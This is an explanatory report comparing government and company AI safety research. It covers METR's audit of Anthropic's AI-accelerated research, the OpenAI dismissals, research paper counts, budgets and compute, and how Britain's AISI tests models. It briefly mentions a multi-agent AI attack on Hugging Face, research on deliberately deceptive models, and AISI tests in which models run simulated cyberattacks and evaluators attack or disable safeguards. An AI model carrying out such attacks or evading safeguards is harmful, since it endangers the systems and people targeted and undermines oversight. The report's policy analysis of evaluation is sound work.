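From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

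METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure was a score that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

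Readers cannot fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That is a serious reason if faster AI development is itself dangerous. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Government inspectors would also have to keep trade secrets, but public authority could give someone other than the company the final decision on a disputed redaction.

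METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was accelerating its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

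In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR influenced the decision, but without METR the public would not have known that Anthropic was less confident in private than in its published assessment.

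### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak frankly to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

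The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. A company that lets outsiders see its secrets needs rules about how employees share them, and OpenAI's system of approved conversations could protect staff by making clear what they may discuss. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious, and an evaluator would struggle to detect what they withheld. OpenAI investigated the matter itself, so neither the employees nor METR could rely on an independent ruling. A public authority could offer employees a protected channel outside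 their employer's control.

### A pact with no announced monitoring

In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

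The accord may still have helped. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, and signed them within two months, far faster than Congress usually passes a law. But before the accord, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit evaluators, so the companies might have acted without it.

Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall short of Altman's earlier promise. If so, the official pledge is weaker than what a company had already offered voluntarily. Journalists and critics can compare a company's conduct with its promises, as they did here, but they cannot inspect its records or penalise it for breaking a promise.

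### Contract or public authority

These episodes bear on whether contractual independence can replace public authority, which is the main disagreement with those who want governments to catch up. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that it cannot, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors might disqualify some METR employees from evaluating Anthropic.

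METR at least takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Other evaluators sell their services, so they have a commercial interest in more evaluation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among measures to improve AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which does such audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the work for bias, so this conflict of interest is no reason to dismiss the ranking, but a government that relied only on private advice would have trouble avoiding such conflicts.

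Amodei's comparison with banking omits that a bank cannot end its supervision by declining to renew a contract, and that the supervisor can usually order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Contracts also cover only the companies that choose to sign them, and the most careless developer may be the least willing to sign.

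Supporters of private evaluation can answer that an agency's legal powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. METR published its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic in early November 2026, when the American testing centre had no permanent leader. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to admit private evaluators and setting the terms, much as many countries require companies to hire private accountants to audit their books. That would preserve the evaluators' expertise, but accepting such a law would mean conceding that contracts alone are not enough.

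The public record so far contains no clear case in which acting on an embedded evaluator's finding would have meant giving up a major release. People who favour private leadership expect publicity, customers and the company's own board to make the company act on such a finding. Those who favour public authority want an official who could delay the release if the company did not act.

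## The view that the comparison counts the wrong research

People who want governments to catch up and people who prefer embedded evaluators mostly agree that safety research is the study of frontier models, preferably before their public release. Other researchers think this definition favours the companies. They argue that much of the harm from AI comes from ordinary products in hospitals, banks, workplaces and homes, and that universities have studied such harm for years. If that work counts as safety research, public research is not as far behind as it seems.

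Companion chatbots are a good example. Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed over 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, and found harms that included verbal abuse, harassment and self-harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes the study, says most AI safety frameworks do not cover such harms because their designers focused on false or toxic answers rather than long relationships with a machine.

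Companies often define the work more narrowly. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the aim of its Alignment Science team as reducing the risk of catastrophes from future AI, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. This aim is reasonable for one team, but anyone who treats it as the whole of safety research will conclude almost by definition that companies lead, since industry produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI. Governments have partly adopted the same priorities, as Britain did when AISI dropped bias from its remit.

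### Five companies and six universities

The best evidence for this view comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

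To find the safety research, they first kept papers whose title or abstract contained words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "oversight", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They also used the model to sort each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, privacy and security, or ethics and bias.

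Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies had 255.

The companies' papers were much more influential. Across all generative AI research, the companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but had 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The universities compared better on the number of safety papers, but Google DeepMind still published more than any one of them.

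Company safety research was mostly about alignment and testing, and became more so over the period. Companies gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias, and research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Some of this decline may reflect a growing reluctance to publish, because Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But company work on alignment and testing grew quickly, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation.

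Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a preoccupation with existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Fear of lawsuits adds to the commercial pressure. Character.AI, for example, faced suits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in their sample on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

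They also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas of high risk in everyday use. These are their results, adjusted for authorship:

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University citations | Company citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 880 | 1,239 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 282 | 971 |
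| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 198 | 581 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 279 | 39 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 226 | 122 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 41 | 19 |

Together these areas made up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. These figures are rough, since the medical search looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" and could miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. They are a better guide to how often researchers write about these fields than to how much safety research they do there, because only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers concerned safety or reliability.

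### Why the findings also support the claim of a lag

The universities published about six times as many papers on medicine and misinformation as the companies did, but only slightly more than twice as many on generative AI overall. Someone who cares mainly about these harms can fairly say that public research is ahead in volume.

But 6% is not much more than 4%, and the universities neglected most of these areas too. They also devoted a smaller share of their generative AI research to safety and reliability than the companies did (12% against 16%). Even in medicine, nine company papers had more citations than 53 university papers.

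University researchers also lack the best evidence about everyday use because the companies hold it. A company can see what people asked its chatbot, how it answered and where it failed. Outsiders rely on press reports, databases of known incidents and a few collections of old conversations. Strauss and colleagues, who criticize the companies' research agenda, therefore call for researchers to have access to company data. Their proposal implies that public researchers know less than the companies about the problems Strauss and colleagues want them to study. A university needs less compute to study harm to patients than to study a frontier model, but it still needs a company's cooperation.

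Part of their argument is also weaker than it was in 2025, when they contrasted immediate harms with the "speculative future dangers" of autonomous models. The attack on Hugging Face came a year later. Harm to patients or borrowers is no less important, but it is now much harder to argue that companies study autonomous models only because of an ideology.

### Gaps in the companies' own agenda

Company research also leaves gaps on the large-scale risks the companies say they worry about. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by three researchers at the think tank IAPS, examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models with human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Only two were about systems that are safe by design, for instance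 because of a mathematical proof. One was about "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. None was mainly about risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

The IAPS researchers doubted that concern for reputation, pressure from regulators or the prospect of a more useful product would lead companies to do more work in any of the three neglected areas. A company that builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, and if it knew how its products could be unsafe, a court may later be more likely to find it negligent. When systems from different companies cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame. Safety by design is a long-term project that is unlikely to improve the next product. In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest therefore called on governments and philanthropists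 to fill the gaps.

The Hugging Face attack, in which many agents worked together, gives this warning more weight. But other researchers have done little to fill the gaps either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Only 45 were about interactions between AI systems, and five were about model organisms. More such work appears in blog posts and preprints, which the analysis left out. Still, these numbers make it hard to argue that public research is ahead wherever companies have been slow.

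### How much safety research is there?

A widely quoted estimate is that 2% of AI research concerns safety. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported this finding from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of papers from China. The centre that houses ETO had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that might welcome evidence that the field is neglected. But ETO's definition of safety covered more than existential risk, which would have raised the figure.

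*Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO's later update with data to the end of 2023, estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number roughly quadrupled, but the rest of AI research grew too, so safety was still about 2% of the total.

ETO's newer figures, in *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon had the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while Google had 363. The totals for the ten most productive companies add up to only about 3% of safety articles worldwide. By this measure, public research is hardly behind at all. However, Google's articles averaged about 200 citations each, more than twice Carnegie Mellon's average.

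Counts that stop in 2024 miss much of the recent growth. The LessWrong analysis used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at its three conferences, and counted fairness and ordinary reliability separately from safety. On this narrow definition, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Stanford HAI used keywords to count "responsible AI" papers, which include work on fairness, privacy and transparency. It found 1,521 at six conferences in 2025, 19% more than the year before. But their share at the four general conferences, which include the three in the LessWrong analysis, had stayed flat at about 8% since 2019.

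Safety research has either grown rapidly or only kept pace with the rest of AI research, depending on the definition. Some of the difference probably comes from the methods, because a fixed keyword list can miss new topics.

### What the counts miss

Companies don't publish everything they learn, partly because of secrecy and partly because, as the IAPS researchers point out, writing a paper takes time. The industry-funded share of papers at leading AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, think this may show companies moving to their own channels. ETO's list of the ten most productive companies includes Bosch, the German engineering firm, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Public bodies can also be missing from the counts if they do classified work or have stopped publishing, as the American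 testing centre has.

Even the share of a company's published research that is about safety can be hard to measure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon objected that the analysis had not covered a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. One also argued that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, which would make safety look like a larger part of their research than it is. Finke had warned from the start that the measure might have little to do with the companies' real priorities.

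Famous companies' papers attract more citations, for reasons that may have little to do with quality. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Companies may fund better work, but researchers also have to cite the papers behind widely used products. A single paper can also change the result. Strauss and colleagues' data appear to lack an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

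Many researchers belong to both sides of the comparison. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind as affiliations. Strauss and colleagues' method gives all the credit for such an author to one institution. In the LessWrong analysis, Google DeepMind's total depended heavily on how papers were credited. When each paper was credited to the organisation that led it, MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, came first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind third with 42. Google DeepMind's total rose to 107 when the analysis counted every paper with an author from the company. The analysis also applied stricter rules to companies than to other organisations when deciding who led a paper.

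University researchers are not necessarily independent of technology companies, either. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers in top journals on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

Keyword searches can also miss obviously relevant papers. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, yet Stanford HAI's search counted only about 67% of the conference's 2025 papers as responsible AI. The IAPS researchers missed some of Google DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of their search terms.

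### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

The largest choice in any count is whether to include AI ethics, which studies matters such as discrimination, accountability and working conditions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Leaving out the pure ethics papers would remove almost half of these papers.

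AI ethics and AI safety researchers have little contact. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model read 3,555 papers and judge how far each engaged with the other field's concerns and combined them with its own. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's judgements and at first agreed with it only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the model is unlikely to be wrong that a large majority of the papers were disengaged.

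Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared what the two fields study. Only the ethics papers dealt much with algorithms that manage workers, automated decisions that people have no way to challenge, or data collected without consent. Monitoring a model's written reasoning and most research on its inner workings appeared only in the safety papers. Frontier companies have an advantage in that work because they have access to their own models, whereas a researcher can interview warehouse workers without a company's permission to examine its model.

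The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their collection also affects who looks prominent. They took every paper from the two main ethics conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers. This is a sensible way to compare subjects, but a ranking of institutions based on the same collection would be biased toward those laboratories.

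A health ministry and a national security agency could therefore read the same literature and reach different conclusions about government's lag. The ministry would find that universities publish most of the research on its problems but cannot see the companies' records of patients' conversations. The agency, worried about models that help attackers or escape control, would find that companies do much of the most influential work. The two fields share some problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, how to design benchmarks that don't mislead and whose values a model should follow. Public research on these problems could serve both institutions, but with the fields divided as they are now, a count of "safety" papers might include only half of it.

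## How the money, staff and computing power compare

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that on computing every day. But Anthropic used most of that computing to serve customers or make its models more capable, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of its spending on safety research. A rough estimate is possible from the company's public documents.

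### What governments spend

AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). DSIT's research budget for 2026 to 2030 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year, so the institute can't expect to grow much without other funding.

The US Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, "up to" $10 million of this was for CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called. That wording does not guarantee the centre the full amount, although in a letter asking Congress for more, the advocacy group ARI (2026) describes the $10 million as allocated.

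Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, so the minimum for AI was about 3% of the agency's budget. NASA was instructed to spend almost the same amount, $55.3 million, on data from commercial satellites. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, AISI's budget is about $86 million. Britain spends over 50% more on this one institute than the minimum Congress set for all of NIST's AI research, although the American economy is several times larger. Other American agencies also do some of this work outside NIST's budget, such as the nuclear weapons agency's tests with Anthropic.

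Canada promised its own AI safety institute C$50 million over five years when it launched in 2024. That is an average of C$10 million a year, close to CAISI's funding, though Canada is a much smaller country than the United States.

A government can also set up an institute without gaining much ability to test models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by people from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The results are not meant as a ranking, and they cover governance arrangements rather than budgets.

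### What companies spend

Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1* (2026) to the American securities regulator in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion.

Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company also returned to an operating loss, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

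Anthropic's physical computing power probably grew less than its spending. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, notes that the $9.9 billion spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter includes $5 billion for short-term capacity. This capacity cost considerably more than it would have under a multi-year contract.

There is less information about OpenAI. Its costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. Nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

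| Organisation | Figure | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million (about $86 million) | Each financial year | The institute's funding | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | £240 million | 2026–2030 | Allocation in the department's research budget | Department's research budget |
| AISI | Over 100 people | 2025–26 | Technical staff only | DSIT |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Research, standards and testing | Federal Budget IQ |
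| NIST | At least $55 million | Fiscal year 2026 | AI research and measurement, including CAISI | Federal Budget IQ |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Budget announced at launch | Canadian government |
| Anthropic | $8.945 billion | January–June 2026 | Compute and infrastructure for all purposes | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion | July–September 2026 | Compute and infrastructure for all purposes | You |
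| OpenAI | $34 billion | 2025 | All costs | capefearadvisors |

### How much of a company's spending goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs*. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. One large experiment could have made that week unusual. Labelling is also difficult because some work makes a model both safer and more capable.

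Converting the 6% into dollars also requires knowing how much of Anthropic's computing was for research. Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 60% for 2025. Anthropic's securities filing indicates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. That remainder includes serving free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the research share could be lower than 73%.

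The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- Anthropic's spending for the whole year is twice what it was in the first half.
- Research takes 60% of the spending.
- Safety takes 6% of the research compute, as it did in the week that Anthropic measured.
- Computing for safety research costs the same per unit as other computing.

The estimate is then:

$8.945 billion × 2 × 0.60 × 0.06 ≈ $644 million a year

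This is about 7.5 times AISI's budget, 12 times the minimum for NIST's AI research and 64 times the most that CAISI could receive. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safety compute per year | Multiple of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $644 million | 7.5 |
| Research takes 73% of spending | $784 million | 9.1 |
| Research takes 50% of spending | $537 million | 6.3 |
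| Safety takes 3% of research compute | $322 million | 3.8 |
| Safety takes 1% of research compute | $107 million | 1.3 |
| Spending continues all year at the third-quarter rate of $9.9 billion | $1.43 billion | 16.6 |

It is fairly certain that Anthropic spends more than AISI, but how many times more is uncertain. With the other assumptions unchanged, the two amounts would be equal only if safety's share of research compute were about 0.8%, less than a seventh of Anthropic's estimate. The calculation also leaves out the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers, whereas AISI's budget has to cover its staff.

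The estimate is biased in the other direction if some of what Anthropic labels safety research is work it would have done anyway to improve its products. Outsiders cannot check this from the accounts. Gan quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Comparing total spending instead would greatly exaggerate how far public safety research is behind. Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about 210 times AISI's budget. Klyman and colleagues give a similar ratio for 2021, more than 225 to 1, but they compare worldwide industrial investment in AI with American government funding for academic AI research.

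On the original assumptions, Anthropic puts 3.6% of its total compute spending into safety research. A company can therefore outspend a government on safety while treating it as a small part of its business. There is no technical reason the share has to be this small. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The pledge covered a fixed stock of compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

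Spending seven times as much on safety doesn't necessarily produce seven times as much knowledge. In Gan's model of an AI company, safety learning depends on the share of compute, s, that goes to safety:

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s/s₀)

In this formula, s₀ is a starting share of 5%, and y is the rate of learning relative to the rate at that share. Doubling the share to 10% gives ½ + ½√2, or about 1.2, so the company learns only about a fifth faster. Gan assumed these values rather than measuring them. The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying the models the company already has in use. A government institute would need access to the company's records to learn the same things, however large its own computing budget.

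### Pay and staff

Most white-collar employees of the American government are on the General Schedule pay scale, which had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. That was less than the $200,000 minimum that OpenAI advertised for its evaluation job.

Universities also pay much less than companies. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while AI research scientists at companies such as Meta received $335,000 in total compensation. The professors' average covers all of computer science, and AI professors may earn more. As the pay gap would suggest, new AI PhDs have shifted toward companies. They were about equally likely to go to universities or companies in 2011, but nearly 70% went into the private sector in 2020.

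Klyman and colleagues think that researchers go to companies both for the pay and because they can run larger experiments there. More compute in the public sector could therefore help with recruitment even if salaries stayed the same.

AISI has nevertheless hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it compares better with the private sector in staff than in money. It has at least 100 technical employees, while METR has six people inside Anthropic and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. But AISI's employees have to cover several companies' models and at least seven research areas, from cyberattacks to AI's influence on people's opinions.

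### Computing power

In 2024, Klyman and colleagues estimated that companies had over 1,000 times as much compute as universities. They based much of this estimate on purchases of Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip. In the same week, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000, almost 1,200 times as many. Academics with any access typically had between one and eight chips.

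Even then, public computing power was scarcer in some places than in others. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre had more than 10,000 H100 chips for academics, over 30 times as many as Princeton bought. Meta ordered about 35 times as many as the Swiss centre had.

Comparing 2026 spending gives a ratio similar to the old one for the United States. Congress provided $30 million for fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was close to $40 billion at an annual rate, or about 1,300 times as much. The ratio is about 800 to 1 if only 60% of Anthropic's compute was for research. Counting only one company may understate industry's lead, but the comparison also leaves out universities' own machines and other grants, and a dollar does not buy every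 organisation the same amount of computing.

AISI is in a much better position than an American university. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion (roughly $2 billion) worth of public compute, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Britain's future exascale machines, the next and much faster class of supercomputer. Anthropic spent that much about every 18 days in the third quarter, but the British money buys machines that last for years, and AISI shares them with other researchers. This is a lot of computing power for testing an existing model, but too little to build frontier models independently and keep up with the companies.

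The gap in spending is also growing quickly. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic kept up that rate for another year and the share for safety stayed the same, its spending on safety compute would rise from 7.5 to about 30 times AISI's budget. No company can quadruple its spending indefinitely, but even much slower growth would widen the gap while AISI's funding stays roughly flat.

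### What a good test costs

Testing a model costs far less than training one, because a tester only has to run it. AISI, for example, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos model attempt a simulated 32-step cyberattack ten times, and it completed every step in three of those attempts. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that each success cost about $2,900 to $3,500, including the failed attempts. The estimate assumes that the model took about as long as an earlier one had. At that rate, all ten attempts would cost roughly $10,000, which even a small agency could afford.

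But AISI has also found that tests using little computing power can miss much of what a model can do. For its *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, researchers gave models different limits on the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for each task. They measured each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

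On cybersecurity tasks, the best recent models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agency that tested only at the lower limit would have underestimated what the same model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. The upward trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

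A low token limit is misleading partly because it cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens are most useful when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a test of health questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual token limit. A low budget is therefore a bigger problem for an agency that studies cyberattacks than for one that studies medical advice.

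Newer models make better use of extra tokens. The AI Security Institute reported in March that it and the private evaluator Irregular had both found that newer models kept improving at high token limits, while older models gained less. Tests run with a token budget that was adequate a year ago may therefore underestimate today's models by a wider margin.

Testing also becomes more expensive as models take on longer tasks. AISI's researchers estimate that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. Falling prices will offset some of the added cost, but an agency that wants to find a new model's limits will usually have to give it longer tasks than it gave the previous model, and repeat them enough times to get a reliable result.

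MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The smallest bodies would find such evaluations hardest to fund. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing in six days. If CAISI had to pay for computing at that rate, its maximum allocation for 2026 would last five months, even if it spent nothing on salaries.

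AISI is trying to work out the smallest test budget that gives a reliable result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If it succeeds, small agencies could learn much more from the money they have. Otherwise they will need larger budgets or free computing power from the companies whose models they test.

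## What Britain's AI Security Institute has achieved and what it depends on

AISI is the best test of whether a well-funded public body can keep up with AI companies. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, as cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). In three years AISI has become expert enough to find weaknesses that the companies missed. But it needs other people's permission to see a new model, and it temporarily lost that permission in September 2026.

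### A quick start

Britain avoided some of the usual delays by starting AISI as a taskforce outside the normal chain of command. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than companies do. They say the Civil Service Commission, which oversees fair competition for government jobs, helped by supporting urgent recruitment of specialists.

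Between October 2023 and February 2024, according to its progress reports, AISI took on 23 researchers, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing unreleased models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led safety research at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

### How a test reaches the company and the public

Companies often give testers little time, so AISI does much of the work before a model arrives. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains that staff design the experiments, decide how to score them and draft the report in advance. This also makes it harder to change the method after seeing an unwelcome result.

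Once AISI has the model, it first runs automated tests in many areas. These take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up. If the model seems much better than its predecessors at something dangerous, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as inventing new attacks on its safeguards. The most worrying results require extensive work by outside experts and sometimes studies with volunteers, which can take several weeks. AISI described this sequence as an ideal it was still working toward. If a company allows only a few days, AISI has time for little more than the automated tests.

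AISI also asks for more access than customers get: a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards, and permission to train the model further, since a determined attacker might manage all of these. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that it often lacks the access needed for further training, and lists this as one reason its results may understate what models can do.

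AISI uses code names for companies and individual tests, and only staff on a named list may know the details. It reports its findings to the company before release so the company can fix weaknesses. It does not certify that a model is safe, because it thinks the science is too immature.

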